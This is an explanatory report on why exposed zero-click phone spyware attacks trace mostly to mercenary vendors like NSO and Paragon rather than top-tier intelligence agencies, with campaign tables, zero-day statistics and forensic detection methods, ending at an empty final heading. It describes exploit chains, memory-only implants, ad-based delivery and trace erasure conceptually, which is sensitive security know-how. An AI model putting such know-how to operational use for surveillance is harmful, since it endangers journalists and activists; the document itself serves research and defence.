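# Why most exposed zero-click phone hacking is traced to mercenary spyware rather than top-tier intelligence agencies

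## What is a zero-click phone attack, and who carries them out?

A zero-click attack compromises a phone or other device without its user tapping, opening or approving anything. Governments use these attacks for espionage and surveillance. A successful attacker can usually read messages and email, copy photos and contacts, track the phone's location, and switch on its microphone and camera. Some states build their own tools, but many more buy mercenary spyware, which is the term for phone-hacking products that companies sell to governments. The best known is Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO Group. Google calls these companies commercial surveillance vendors, or vendors for short.

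Researchers have traced most publicly known zero-click attacks to governments that bought their tools from a vendor. They have traced very few to top-tier agencies, the intelligence services that can develop their own attacks or commission them exclusively. Israel, China and the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) have such services. This pattern seems odd, because those agencies have the most money and skill. It may reflect how states actually hack phones, or only which hacks become public. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing how the attacks work and who carries out each part.

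### From a message to an implant

A phone processes a lot of data that its owner never asked for. When a message arrives, software has to parse it, which means reading the raw bytes and working out what they represent. A zero-click attack exploits a flaw in that software. A specially made message, call or image triggers the flaw during processing, before anything appears on the screen, according to CERT-FR's *Mobile Phones Threat Landscape Since 2015* (2025), a survey by the French government's cyber-incident team.

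Attackers usually get in through messaging apps, since most phones have one and it constantly fetches new data. In 2019 attackers installed Pegasus on Android phones and iPhones through a flaw in how WhatsApp processed calls. In a 2024 campaign with Graphite, spyware from the Israeli company Paragon, the attackers apparently added targets to a WhatsApp group and then sent a PDF, which the victims' phones processed automatically. Code that decodes pictures and video is another weak point, because it has to handle so many formats. In 2020 Samsung fixed a flaw that had been in one image decoder since 2014.

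An exploit is code that takes advantage of such a flaw. If attackers use the flaw before the software's maker has released a fix, it is a zero-day, and the exploit works even on a fully updated phone. One exploit is rarely enough, because it gets the attacker into only a single app. The operating system keeps each app in a sandbox, which blocks access to other apps' data and to most of the phone. A second exploit has to break out of the sandbox, and usually a third has to reach the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, hardware and permissions. The whole sequence, from first contact to full control, is an exploit chain. The attacker can then run the implant, the spying program itself.

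Many implants exist only in the phone's working memory. They leave few traces, which CERT-FR notes hampers both detection and later forensic work. But a reboot removes them, and the attacker then has to infect the phone again. An attacker who wants to leave nothing on the device therefore has to send the exploit more often, which creates more chances for someone to catch it.

Launching an attack takes the operator little more effort than filling in a form. Amnesty International's *Inside Pegasus* (2026) reconstructs the process from NSO's training and marketing material, which became public through a lawsuit that WhatsApp and its owner, Meta, brought against the company. The operator enters a phone number. The system then "fingerprints" the device by checking whether it is a smartphone, whether it runs Android or iOS, whether it is switched on, which network it is using, whether it is abroad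 and which apps it has. The results determine which exploit, if any, suits the phone. The operator approves the attempt, the system carries it out, and the dashboard shows whether it succeeded.

### Which attacks deserve the name

Amnesty International's glossary of the surveillance industry describes "zero-click" as a marketing term, and people use it loosely. A one-click attack, by contrast, requires the target to do something, typically open a link. In summer 2025, a human rights lawyer from Pakistan's Balochistan province received such a link over WhatsApp from an unknown number. Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025) attributes the link to Predator, spyware from the vendor Intellexa. NSO calls one-click methods "triggered" and zero-click methods "covert".

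Malicious web pages fall in between, and many attacks called zero-click are of this kind. The attacker puts an exploit chain on a page, and the chain runs when the phone's browser loads the page. The victim has to visit the page but doesn't have to fall for a suspicious link or approve a download.

Vendors sell ways to bring about that visit. With an internet provider's help, a government can intercept a target's ordinary browsing and redirect it to the exploit. CERT-FR classifies a Predator attack that works this way as zero-click. Its parent agency, ANSSI, saw a Pegasus client do much the same in the client's own country in 2020, with the active help of a national provider. Intellexa also has a product called Aladdin, which delivers the exploit through an advertisement. According to company documents described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Predator Spyware Maker Intellexa Evades Sanctions,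 New Victims Identified*, the target only has to view the ad.

Other attacks need nothing from the user but require the attacker to be nearby. Intellexa's Triton targets the baseband processor, the chip that handles the phone's connection to the mobile network, and works only with a device that imitates a cell tower.

The delivery method affects who can attack whom. Redirecting someone's browsing requires a cooperative or compromised network, which a government can get most easily at home, whereas an exploit sent through iMessage or WhatsApp can reach a phone anywhere. The number of zero-click cases also depends on whether attacks through web pages are counted.

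### Agencies, contractors, vendors and brokers

Some state agencies build their own tools. In CERT-FR's view, they do this mostly for reasons of sovereignty. It takes a lot of money and staff. Other tools come from contractors. Some contractors, including some in China, Russia and the United Arab Emirates, work for a single state. Others sell only to a few allied agencies, like the firm linked to the iPhone exploit kit Coruna.

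At the other end are vendors with customers around the world. Most operate out of Europe, Israel and India. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, mapped the spyware market in *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (2024) and traced connections between 435 entities in 42 countries.

Brokers trade in exploits rather than finished spyware. Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026) describes brokers and resellers as essential connectors in the supply chain. Brokers can sell both to states and to the companies that sell intrusion tools to states. These are the main customers for zero-days, according to *UK NCSC warns about the proliferation of commercial cyber tools and services*, Digital Watch's summary of a British government assessment.

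Because exploits are so widely traded, very different groups can end up using similar ones. Between November 2023 and August 2024, Nobelium, a reputedly Russian state hacking group, may have used an exploit chain that relied on flaws similar to those Intellexa and NSO had exploited. CERT-FR suggests that the group might have bought the exploits from the same broker, or found them on a phone already infected with the vendors' spyware. It adds that some states use commercial tools instead of their own to make attribution harder. A campaign that uses a vendor's product may therefore be the work of a government with the ability to build its own.

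### What the vendor supplies and what the client decides

A client government, one that uses a vendor's spyware, needs little technical skill of its own. NSO, which makes Pegasus, develops the exploits and replaces them as phone makers fix the flaws. It runs the servers that deliver the spyware and carry the stolen data back. Where it can, it sets up separate servers and accounts for each client, so that exposing one client does not expose the others. It also supplies the operators' dashboard and a support centre that watches for security alerts around the clock.

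The client chooses the targets. Its officers open a "case", enter the phone numbers and approve each infection. If the main target is too careful, NSO's training slides suggest infecting the phones of people around them, which Amnesty International takes to include colleagues, friends and family.

A client's licence limits how many people it may target, how many phones it may infect at once and in which countries it may infect them. As a matter of policy, NSO bars most clients from infecting phones in the United States and Israel, though the software is capable of it. The company also limits how often a client may attack the same person and sets a minimum wait between attempts. NSO manages these restrictions through a system named "Abuse Prevention", but Amnesty describes their purpose as protecting the client and NSO from exposure.

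In documents given to customers, NSO says its support staff cannot see whom a client is targeting. But Intellexa, another vendor, appears to have kept remote access to at least some clients' Predator logs, which would have let its staff see live operations and the people targeted, according to Amnesty International's *“Intellexa Leaks” investigation provides further evidence of spyware threats to human rights* (2025).

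### What it costs to burn an exploit

An exploit is most valuable while defenders don't know about the flaw it uses. Once a researcher or the phone's maker catches it in use, the maker can release a fix, and the exploit then fails on every phone that installs the update. People in the trade call this burning the exploit. According to Amnesty International, a full chain of exploits against the latest devices can sell for millions of euros.

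An exposed exploit keeps some of its value because not everyone updates their devices. The military news site SOFX mentions in passing in *NCSC CEO Warns “Cybersecurity Naivety” Must End* (2026) that an iPhone exploit chain called DarkSword appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in March 2026 and put unpatched iPhones and iPads at risk. But the exploit's owner no longer has exclusive use of it. According to CERT-FR, reputedly Russian, Chinese and North Korean attackers exploited the Italian vendor Hacking Team's zero-days in the days and months after a hacktivist leaked its files in 2015.

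Who bears the loss depends on who owns the exploit. The contracts are mostly secret, so what follows is reasoning from the structure of each arrangement:

- An agency that built its own chain bears all of it. It loses the development cost, and it loses access to every target it was reaching that way.
- When a contractor serves a few allied agencies, they all lose the tool together, including those that had nothing to do with the discovery. Their contracts settle who pays for a new one.
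- A vendor has to find or buy a replacement, or its product stops working. Its clients lose access in the meantime, but the client whose operation gave the exploit away suffers no more than the others, unless the vendor punishes it.
- A broker who has sold an exploit and collected the money has passed the risk to the buyer. A broker still waiting for instalments, or hoping to sell the same exploit again, has not.

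A client government therefore has less financial reason to be careful than an agency with its own tools, and the vendor has a strong reason to police its clients. NSO's waiting periods are consistent with this.

### How many governments buy

The usual estimate, that about 100 countries have bought commercial intrusion software, comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The agency gave that figure in April 2026, up from 80 in 2023, SOFX reported. The 2023 estimate covered purchases over the previous decade and drew on classified intelligence as well as industry, academic and open sources, according to The Record's *More than 80 countries have purchased spyware, British cyber agency warns*. In 2023 the NCSC also judged that the sector would "almost certainly" expand over the following five years. Annabel W repeated that judgement in *From the cyber proliferation threat all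 the way to Pall Mall*, a blog post from the agency's assessment team.

This figure counts buyers of any intrusion software, and much of that software has no zero-click capability. Some of the countries bought it for legitimate police work, and a country that bought it years ago may not have a working system today. The number of governments able to launch a zero-click attack this year is therefore probably well below 100, though nobody has published a figure. The NCSC, the source of this best-known count of spyware buyers, is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency of Britain, which is a Five Eyes member.

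### Five explanations for the skew

An attack enters the public record only when it is exposed, meaning that somebody has detected it, published the finding and tied it to an operator or a vendor. Many cases do not meet all three conditions. Apple and other platforms send threat notifications to users they believe an attacker has individually targeted. In November 2026 Apple sent them to iPhone users in 99 countries, including members of the German parliament, but International Business Times UK's *Apple Issues iPhone Spyware Warnings in 99 Countries* (2026) reported no confirmed infections.

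If some kinds of attack are likelier than others to get all the way to exposure, the record will suffer from a selection effect, and the mix of known cases will differ from the mix of real ones. A defender who worries about top-tier agencies, such as a company developing frontier AI, would then learn little from how seldom they appear. There are five main candidates for why mercenary spyware dominates the record, and more than one may be true:

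- Client governments are more careless than top-tier agencies, so they get caught more often.
- Vendors' clients are so numerous, and their target lists so long, that they produce far more infections for someone to find.
- Journalists, activists and lawyers, whom client governments often target, can take their phones to forensic groups that publish what they find, while the officials and companies that interest top-tier agencies tend to investigate in private.
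- Top-tier agencies use zero-click attacks on phones less often, because they have other ways of getting the same information.
- Researchers, companies and governments do find agency campaigns but are reluctant to publish them or to name the agency responsible.

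## How lopsided is the public record?

At least nine well-documented campaigns between 2016 and late 2026 attacked phones without any action by the target. Six of them used mercenary spyware. Nobody has firmly tied any of the nine to a top-tier agency. Two more campaigns are borderline because the victim's device had to load a web page or an advertisement first.

### Eleven campaigns

Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, has produced much of the evidence. Its reports usually centre on an exploit, and several governments may use the same one. *The Great iPwn* (2020), for example, describes KISMET, an exploit chain that four Pegasus operators used against journalists at Al Jazeera and that apparently worked through iMessage. The table below has one row for each exploit or delivery route, so KISMET appears once.

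Paragon's Graphite spyware gets two rows because its operators used two separate exploits. Citizen Lab's *Virtue or Vice?* (2025) covers the WhatsApp attacks. *Paragon Spyware Used to Spy on European Journalists* (Schneier, 2025) quotes Citizen Lab's findings on the other exploit, which worked against iPhones.

Both borderline cases are recent. Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection Executive Summary* (2026) documents infections through online advertisements. Antoniuk's *Russian state-linked hackers target iPhone, Android devices in zero-click espionage campaign* (2026) reports that the French security company Sekoia attributed the other campaign, which spread through websites, to the Russian group APT29.

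| Campaign | Date | Delivery route | Vendor or operator | Known targets | Found by | Strength of attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karma | 2016–17 | iMessage | United Arab Emirates (UAE), with a bought exploit | Hundreds, including the chairmen of Al Jazeera and Al Araby TV | Reuters | Press report based on former operatives |
| Pegasus through WhatsApp | 2019 | Missed voice call | NSO clients | At least 1,400 phones | WhatsApp | Firm for NSO |
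| KISMET | 2020, perhaps from 2019 | iMessage | Four Pegasus operators | 36 phones at Al Jazeera, one at Al Araby TV | Citizen Lab | Firm for NSO, medium for Saudi Arabia and the UAE |
| FORCEDENTRY | 2021 | iMessage | NSO clients | A Saudi activist, among others | Citizen Lab | High confidence for NSO |
| Operation Triangulation | 2019–23 | iMessage | Unknown | Staff of the Russian security company Kaspersky, among others | Kaspersky | Disputed: Russia blames the United States |
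| BLASTPASS | 2023 | iMessage | NSO clients | An employee of a Washington-based civil society group, journalists in India | Citizen Lab, Amnesty International | High confidence for NSO |
| Graphite through WhatsApp | 2024 | Group chat and PDF | Paragon clients | Over 90 people notified | WhatsApp, with help from Citizen Lab | Firm for Paragon |
| Graphite on iPhones | Early 2025 | iMessage | One Paragon client | Two European journalists | Apple and Citizen Lab | High confidence for Paragon |
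| WhatsApp and Apple chain | 2025 | WhatsApp, then a flaw in Apple's image software | Unknown | Fewer than 200 people notified | WhatsApp and Apple | None public |
| AdFection (borderline) | 2024–25 | Advertisements | Candiru, an Israeli vendor | At least 45 devices at Al Jazeera | Citizen Lab | High confidence for Candiru |
| APT29 websites (borderline) | Reported November 2026 | Hacked and fake websites | APT29 | Users in Ukraine, the United States and Europe | Sekoia | One company's attribution |

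The table is not exhaustive. Researchers have described several other iPhone exploit chains that NSO's clients used, and one from the Israeli vendor QuaDream. Adding them would make the record more lopsided.

Confirmed infections with mercenary spyware also outnumber confirmed zero-click attacks, because finding Pegasus on a phone does not by itself show how it got there. Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) reports with high confidence that someone hacked University of Belgrade rector Vladan Đokić with Pegasus in 2026. Citizen Lab also found that Pegasus had infected Stelios Kouloglou's phone while he sat on the European Parliament committee investigating the spyware.

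Even when researchers have the exploit, they may not know whether it needed a click. Between July 2024 and February 2025, malicious images aimed at Samsung phones turned up on VirusTotal, a site for checking suspicious files. Their filenames suggested that they had arrived over WhatsApp. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of the previous year's zero-days, classes the attack as one-click. WhatsApp is not meant to download images automatically from untrusted contacts, so the target would normally have had to tap the picture, and Google had no evidence that the attackers could get around this. The table therefore leaves out the Samsung case. It includes the 2025 attacks on Apple devices because a second flaw, in WhatsApp itself, could make the target's device process content from an address the attacker chose.

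### How far the count moves

Several of the eleven campaigns could reasonably go in a different column.

| Way of counting | Mercenary spyware | State hacking group or programme | No agreed operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nine clear zero-click cases | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| The same, with Karma as a bought tool | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| The same nine, with Triangulation as American | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| All eleven, including the borderline cases | 7 | 2 | 2 |
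| Every doubtful choice made in favour of states | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Every doubtful choice made in favour of vendors | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows are extremes. One leaves out AdFection and assigns both unattributed campaigns to states, while the other leaves out APT29 and assigns both campaigns to vendors. Mercenary spyware accounts for a majority in both rows, between six and ten cases out of ten.

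Karma is the hardest case to classify. DarkMatter, an Emirati cybersecurity company working for the UAE government, bought the exploit in 2016, according to a Reuters investigation that Citizen Lab summarises. Karma's operators belonged to Project Raven, a UAE hacking programme that employed former American intelligence staff. The exploit worked during several periods in 2016 and 2017. The UAE had therefore bought its access to phones, as a Pegasus client does, but it ran the attacks through its own programme instead of a vendor's service. Karma counts as a state campaign if cases are classified by operator, but as a vendor case if they are classified by the origin of the exploit.

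AdFection is a borderline case, partly because it hit computers as well as phones (Dent, 2026, *CitizenLab details new spyware triggered by online advertising*). The ads came from Discover-Tech, an Israeli company that presents itself as a legitimate advertising business. When an app or website displayed an ad, code in it contacted the company's server, which apparently used the device's IP address and advertising identifier to decide whether to attack. Most devices received nothing more, but those selected were sent code that ran without a click. EconoTimes' *Citizen Lab Links Discover-Tech Ads to Candiru Spyware Attacks* (2026) explains the attribution to Candiru. Logs from infected devices showed contact with Discover-Tech's servers and then with one of Candiru's, and a spyware sample from Al Jazeera was compared with a Candiru attack that Citizen Lab had captured in 2021.

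Smalley's *Zero-click spyware infecting devices through online ads, researchers say* (2026) reports that Discover-Tech's ads infected devices belonging to at least 45 Al Jazeera journalists. But EconoTimes specifies that 45 is the number of devices targeted, not confirmed infections, and the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Israeli ad-tech firm enables spyware targeting* (2026) also uses the figure for targeting. Smalley reports that the ads also appeared on NATO and US Defense Department networks, though the researchers did not report how many officials' devices the attackers compromised.

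The case for including APT29 is weaker than the word "zero-click" in the headline suggests. The group planted malicious code on legitimate websites, built imitations of others and compromised a Ukrainian web analytics service, but victims still had to visit an affected page. APT29 is also known as Nobelium, whose attacks in 2023 and 2024 apparently used exploits resembling those of Intellexa and NSO. If page visits count as zero-click, the table should also include those earlier attacks and the Pegasus and Predator operations that redirected people's browsing, which would increase both sides of the count.

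How lopsided the record looks depends more on what is counted than on any single case. All six of the clear mercenary campaigns involve two companies, NSO and Paragon. Counted by supplier, the record has two vendors, one government programme and two unknowns, which is hardly lopsided. Counting the governments behind the attacks makes it look more lopsided, since KISMET alone had four operators. Counting victims does the same, since the 2019 WhatsApp campaign involved at least 1,400 phones, while Karma had hundreds of targets. None of these counts comes close to the real total. Citizen Lab suspected that the KISMET infections it saw were a minuscule fraction of the attacks that used the exploit.

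The cases aren't independent either. Al Jazeera or its chairman appears in three of the eleven campaigns. Because the record draws so heavily on a few closely watched victims, it can't give a precise ratio of vendor attacks to agency attacks. It does support the weaker claim that researchers have repeatedly caught mercenary spyware in zero-click attacks on phones and have not yet agreed on a case against a top-tier agency.

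### Google's figures for 2025

Google's review offers a larger sample, though of something different. It covers every zero-day that Google knows attackers exploited in 2025, in any product. The total was 90, and Google attributed 42 of them, as The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026) reported:

| Who exploited the flaw | Firm | Likely | Total |
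|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial surveillance vendors and their clients | 15 | 3 | 18 |
| State espionage groups | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Financially motivated criminals | not split | not split | 9 |

For the first time, Google attributed more zero-days to spyware vendors than to state espionage groups. But the difference is only three flaws, and Google left 48 unattributed. If it traced four of those to states and none to vendors, states would be ahead.

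These figures count flaws, and a single attack may use several. In one Android exploit chain that Charrier and colleagues describe, the attackers combined three flaws, one each in the Chrome browser, a graphics library and the Linux kernel. Only 15 of the year's 90 zero-days were in mobile operating systems. If every attack had needed three, those 15 would amount to five exploit chains. There had been 17 mobile zero-days in 2023 and 9 in 2024. Google attributes the latest increase partly to longer chains and to researchers recovering more of each chain, so the increase does not necessarily mean that attackers hacked more phones.

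Counting flaws can also greatly understate vendor activity. A flaw exploited by a vendor's product counts once, whether one client uses the product against one person or twenty clients use it against hundreds. An agency that uses its own exploit on a handful of targets adds just as much to the total.

Nearly half of the zero-days, 43, were in technology that organisations use, such as firewalls, corporate software and the systems that run virtual machines. Spyware vendors concentrated on phones and browsers, while just over half of the zero-day attacks attributed to state groups targeted security appliances and edge devices, such as routers, that connect an organisation's network to the outside. The vendors' lead on phones is therefore probably wider than 18 to 15.

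Chinese groups account for much of this difference. Google linked at least 10 of the 15 state zero-days to them, twice as many as in 2024 but fewer than the 12 in 2023. The groups focused on network equipment, which usually can't run the detection software that companies install on laptops and servers. An intruder in this equipment can keep access for a long time and reach a whole organisation instead of one person. Google counted 14 zero-days in edge devices and thinks the true number is higher because attacks on them are hard to detect.

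Google regularly attributes zero-day attacks on other kinds of equipment to China's hackers, so their absence from the table of phone campaigns can't mean that they lack zero-days or that researchers never catch or name them. Like the phone record, the review is incomplete, because it covers only flaws that someone detected and disclosed. Google says that vendors and their clients have become more careful about concealing their operations, which probably hinders discovery.

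### Bought capability or own capability

The UAE shows the problem with sorting cases into "vendors" and "states", because the same government can appear as a state hacker, as a vendor's client and as something in between. According to The Record, the 15 zero-days that Google attributes to states include some exploited by a group based in the UAE. Citizen Lab concluded with medium confidence that one of the four KISMET operators also worked for the UAE, and that operator used Pegasus. Karma falls in between, since it was a bought exploit used in a government programme.

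Clement Lecigne, a Google security engineer, told The Record that most of the spyware vendors his team tracks "primarily sell to nation-states". When researchers attribute an attack to NSO or Paragon, they are naming the supplier of a state operation, but they often can't name the state. For KISMET, Citizen Lab linked one of the four operators to Saudi Arabia and another to the UAE, mainly because of where each operator's targets were and because of overlaps with earlier cases. It thought it less likely that both worked for the UAE, and it could not identify the other two operators. Italy admitted to using Paragon's Graphite spyware, according to Schneier, but such admissions are rare.

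Some clients come from countries with capable intelligence agencies of their own. Citizen Lab identified suspected Graphite deployments in Australia, Canada and Israel, among other places, and found possible links to the Ontario Provincial Police in Canada. A police force can't normally borrow its country's most secret intelligence tools for a criminal case, so even a country with excellent exploits can have public bodies that buy Graphite.

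A better distinction is between bought capability and own capability. A government has bought its capability if it relies on an exploit or complete spyware service sold commercially, which other governments may also be using. An agency has its own capability if it developed the exploit chain itself or commissioned it for its exclusive use. Tools from contractors that serve a few allied agencies fall between the two, but are closer to own capability because outsiders can't buy them.

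On this basis, seven of the nine clear campaigns, including Karma, used bought capability. The other two have no agreed operator. None is an established case of an operator using its own capability, although Triangulation may be one. Adding APT29 wouldn't provide one, because Sekoia found the group using exploits for flaws that already had fixes, which a group can obtain without discovering anything itself. The question is why nearly all exposed zero-click attacks on phones involve capabilities that governments bought, and so few, perhaps only one, involve a capability that an agency kept for itself.

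## How do zero-click infections come to light?

The victim of a zero-click attack usually notices nothing, so investigators have to find the first sign elsewhere. They have six main ways to do this, and each works better against some attackers than others.

| Route | What it usually yields | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Examining a phone | Infection dates, names of malicious processes, sometimes the exploit | Phones nobody submits, deleted or overwritten traces, unfamiliar implants |
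| Platform telemetry (data a company collects from its own service) | Attempts against many users at once | Attacks that look like normal use or go through another company's software |
| Scanning the internet for vendors' servers | A vendor's infrastructure and hints about its clients | Most targets' names, servers built for a single operation |
| Monitoring a network | The time of an infection and the servers involved | Devices on other networks, ordinary-looking traffic to unknown servers |
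| Leaks | Product designs, prices, customers | Most victims, anything after the leak |
| Court cases | Internal documents and sworn testimony | Operators whom nobody can sue, sealed evidence |

### Examining a phone

Examiners rarely see an implant running. They usually start with a backup or a bundle of diagnostic files exported from the phone, and search it for side effects of the attack.

Investigators can check an iPhone's database of how much data each process, or running program, has sent and received. An implant that runs as a separate process can leave its name there after the implant is gone. Crash logs also help, because exploits work by making software misbehave, and an attempt that goes slightly wrong can crash the program it attacks. Sometimes the malicious file remains among the phone's message attachments, even though the owner never saw a message.

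Amnesty International's *Forensic Methodology Report* describes the traces that Pegasus left on the phones of human rights defenders and journalists in several countries, including traces of zero-click attacks going back to May 2018. Amnesty also released free software that searches a phone's backup for such traces. This made checking a phone much easier, but the software can only find traces already linked to spyware.

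Restarting a phone can wipe an implant from working memory, but process records, crash logs and attachments may survive because they are in permanent storage. This evidence can still be lost if the phone overwrites old logs or the spyware deletes its traces. Android phones generally keep fewer useful records than iPhones, so finding no traces on an Android phone is weaker evidence that it was not infected.

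### FORCEDENTRY, from an activist's phone to Apple's patch

In March 2021 Citizen Lab examined an anonymous Saudi activist's iPhone and found that Pegasus had infected it. The researchers had a backup of the phone but did not yet know how the spyware had got in. Later that year they re-examined the backup and found suspicious message attachments that had arrived shortly before the infection.

The files' names ended in ".gif", but none was a GIF. Twenty-seven were copies of one tiny Photoshop file, and each copy had crashed the program that processes images for iMessage. Four more were PDFs containing image data in JBIG2, an old compression format for scanned documents. A flaw in Apple's code for decoding PDFs let the attacker run code on the phone.

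Citizen Lab sent the files to Apple on 7 September 2021. Apple confirmed that the files exploited a zero-day, and it released a fix on 13 September.

Citizen Lab linked the spyware to NSO through the phone's database of network use. The spyware had incompletely erased its records there, deleting an entry from one table but leaving the entries in another table that referred to it. Citizen Lab had seen this mistake only with NSO's Pegasus. One of the spyware's process names, "setframed", had also appeared in a Pegasus attack on an Al Jazeera journalist in July 2020.

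Amnesty International had recorded a successful zero-click attack on a fully updated iPhone 12 in July 2021, and Citizen Lab believed it used the same exploit. Two groups therefore had traces of the attack before either had the files Apple needed to identify the flaw. Those files survived because the attackers left them on the phone and somebody kept a backup. If the spyware had deleted both sets of database entries and the attachments, Citizen Lab might have had an infected phone but no copy of the exploit, and weaker evidence linking the attack to NSO.

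### Evidence from outside the phone

A platform can detect attacks on people who would never think to have their phones checked. Citizen Lab, which helped WhatsApp investigate the 2019 Pegasus attacks, identified more than 100 of the roughly 1,400 targets as journalists, human rights defenders and other members of civil society. Most of the others have not been named publicly.

A vendor tends to set up its servers in similar ways, so once researchers know how one responds to a connection, they can scan the internet for others that respond identically. In *Hooking Candiru*, Citizen Lab reported finding more than 750 websites linked to Candiru's spyware this way. It then used internet traffic data to find a computer in contact with that infrastructure. The owner, a politically active person in Western Europe, let the researchers copy the drive, and they recovered Candiru's Windows spyware from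 it. Microsoft used the sample to find two Windows flaws and at least 100 victims.

NSO redesigned its network several times, but its repeated security mistakes let Amnesty International keep track of it. Recorded Future (2025), an American security company, later tracked eight clusters of Candiru servers. Tracking servers is much less promising against an agency that builds separate infrastructure for each operation, since a fingerprint from one server would not help identify the next.

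Network monitoring can catch an attack as it happens, but only if it is already in place. KISMET came to light this way. Al Jazeera journalist Tamer Almisshal suspected that someone was hacking his phone, and in January 2020 he agreed to send its traffic through a connection that Citizen Lab could monitor. In July the phone contacted a server that Citizen Lab had already identified, through its scans, as one that installed Pegasus. Citizen Lab and Al Jazeera's technicians then found the other hacked phones at the broadcaster. Kaspersky likewise discovered Operation Triangulation by monitoring its own Wi-Fi network.

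Leaks and lawsuits show how spyware companies work. Intellexa never answered Amnesty International's detailed questions, and in 2023 Greece's data protection authority fined it for failing to cooperate with an investigation. Much of what outsiders now know about its operations comes from leaked documents, sales material and training videos. A former senior employee sued Candiru, and the filings showed that it had grown from 12 employees in 2015 to 70 by 2018, according to Recorded Future. Documents unsealed in 2024 in WhatsApp's suit against NSO described Erised, another exploit that worked through WhatsApp. NSO kept using it after WhatsApp sued.

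Agencies can have leaks too, but they are much harder to sue. American courts rejected NSO's argument that it shared its government clients' immunity, but a real intelligence agency would have a better chance of claiming immunity. Vendors also need salespeople, training material and support for many customers, which create documents and repeated patterns that outsiders can find. The way vendors do business may therefore explain some of the skew in the record, whoever their victims are.

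### AdFection, from network logs to advertisements

The 2026 investigation of Candiru's attacks on Al Jazeera relied much less on examining devices and mainly on network logs that Al Jazeera gave to Citizen Lab. The Hacker News' *Citizen Lab Traces Zero-Click Candiru Spyware Infections at Al Jazeera* (2026) reports that infected devices contacted Discover-Tech, then Candiru's screening server, and then a command-and-control server, which operators use to run the spyware.

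The spyware sample that Citizen Lab compared with its 2021 capture was a Windows program file from one compromised device. It also contained the addresses of command servers that matched Citizen Lab's fingerprint for Candiru. Citizen Lab did not name the government responsible.

Much of the remaining evidence came from Discover-Tech's own lapses. *Google drops ad vendor it listed since 2020 after 45-device spyware attack* (Rijo, 2026) lists publicly readable source code for the company's Controlium platform, login records accessible without a password, and nearly four billion bidding records on an open server. The advertising security company Confiant investigated in parallel. Smalley reports that it found signs in the targeting data that the ads had appeared on the networks of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the International Criminal Court and Estonia's information system authority,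 among others.

Google and the advertising trade group IAB Europe had listed Discover-Tech as an approved vendor since 2020 and removed it only in October 2026, after Citizen Lab shared its findings. Checking the ads would have done little to reveal the attacks, because the attack code came separately from Discover-Tech's server.

Citizen Lab's researchers never recovered the exploit that broke into the browser or app, so they inferred that step from how the system was set up. Rijo points out that they also inferred which Controlium accounts belonged to Candiru.

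Other news reports also disagree about whether the attackers infected "at least 45" devices or only targeted them. The Hacker News reports that 45 were targeted. *How Targeted Ads Become a Pipeline for Zero-Click Mercenary Spyware* (Heer, 2026) quotes CBC News, which wrote that all 45 were infected. *Der Trojaner kam per Online-Werbung* (Meineck and Dachwitz, 2026) agrees with CBC and adds that the devices were apparently Windows computers. Citizen Lab's summary says that devices at Al Jazeera "were targeted and infected", which fits either version.

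Investigators could use the logs to count both targeted and infected devices. A device that contacted only the advertising and screening servers was a target, while one that also contacted the command server was almost certainly infected. The safest conclusion is that the attackers targeted at least 45 devices and infected some of them.

AdFection is good evidence that Candiru infected computers at Al Jazeera, but weaker evidence that it infected phones there. The recovered file came from a Windows computer. However, Controlium let customers select targets by mobile advertising ID, so its designers clearly had phones in mind.

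### What happens after Apple sends a warning

Apple has sent threat notifications several times a year since 2021, reaching users in over 150 countries in total. A wave in mid-August 2026 went to 110 countries, according to Malwarebytes' *Apple now uses iPhone alerts for targets of mercenary spyware* (2026), and the November wave went to 99. The same countries can appear in many waves, so the figures can't be added together. The total is also a poor measure of growth, because it already stood at "over 150" in April 2024, when Malwarebytes' *Apple warns people of mercenary attacks via threat notification system* (2024) reported a wave to 92 countries. None of these figures shows how many people received a warning.

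Since 2026 the warning has appeared on the iPhone's Lock Screen and in Settings. Apple also sends an email, and shows a banner when the user signs in to their Apple account on the web. It calls the warnings high-confidence alerts but admits it can never be completely certain. It keeps what triggers them secret so that attackers cannot adapt.

Apple's warnings refer to "mercenary" attacks but do not name the attacker or the region the attack came from, so outsiders cannot tell whether some of them concerned a top-tier agency. A warning also does not prove that the attack worked. Amnesty International's *Apple threat notifications* (2024) explains that a warning means Apple believes someone tried to compromise the device, and that only a forensic analysis can confirm an infection.

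Apple recommends that people who receive its warnings contact the Digital Security Helpline, which is run by the digital rights nonprofit Access Now and takes requests at any hour. Helpline staff don't know why Apple sent a warning, but they can advise the person on what to do next. People also go straight to Citizen Lab, Amnesty International or a local group. An examiner then collects a backup or diagnostic files and looks for traces of spyware. If the examiner finds any, the person's colleagues and friends are obvious people to check next.

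This process exposed a large campaign in Thailand. Apple warned members of Thai civil society in November 2021, and several contacted civil society groups. Citizen Lab's *GeckoSpy*, written with DigitalReach, confirmed Pegasus infections of at least 30 people. The earliest infection dated from October 2020, more than a year before the warnings.

In Italy, WhatsApp's warnings helped researchers make sense of one from Apple. WhatsApp notified several targets of Paragon's Graphite spyware, and Citizen Lab found signs on their Android phones that the spyware had loaded itself into WhatsApp and other apps. Citizen Lab also checked the iPhone of someone who worked closely with them and had received a warning from Apple in November 2024, but none from WhatsApp. The phone held traces of an attempt that June to infect it with unfamiliar spyware. Citizen Lab passed the details to Apple, which confirmed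 that iOS 18 had fixed the flaw used in the attempt.

Serbia may be a similar case. Citizen Lab's *Targeted Surveillance* page mentions the hacked rector of the University of Belgrade and Rade Bajić, a prosecutor who had investigated official corruption and received a notification from Apple. Citizen Lab is still investigating both cases with the SHARE Foundation.

### Does help for civil society create the skew?

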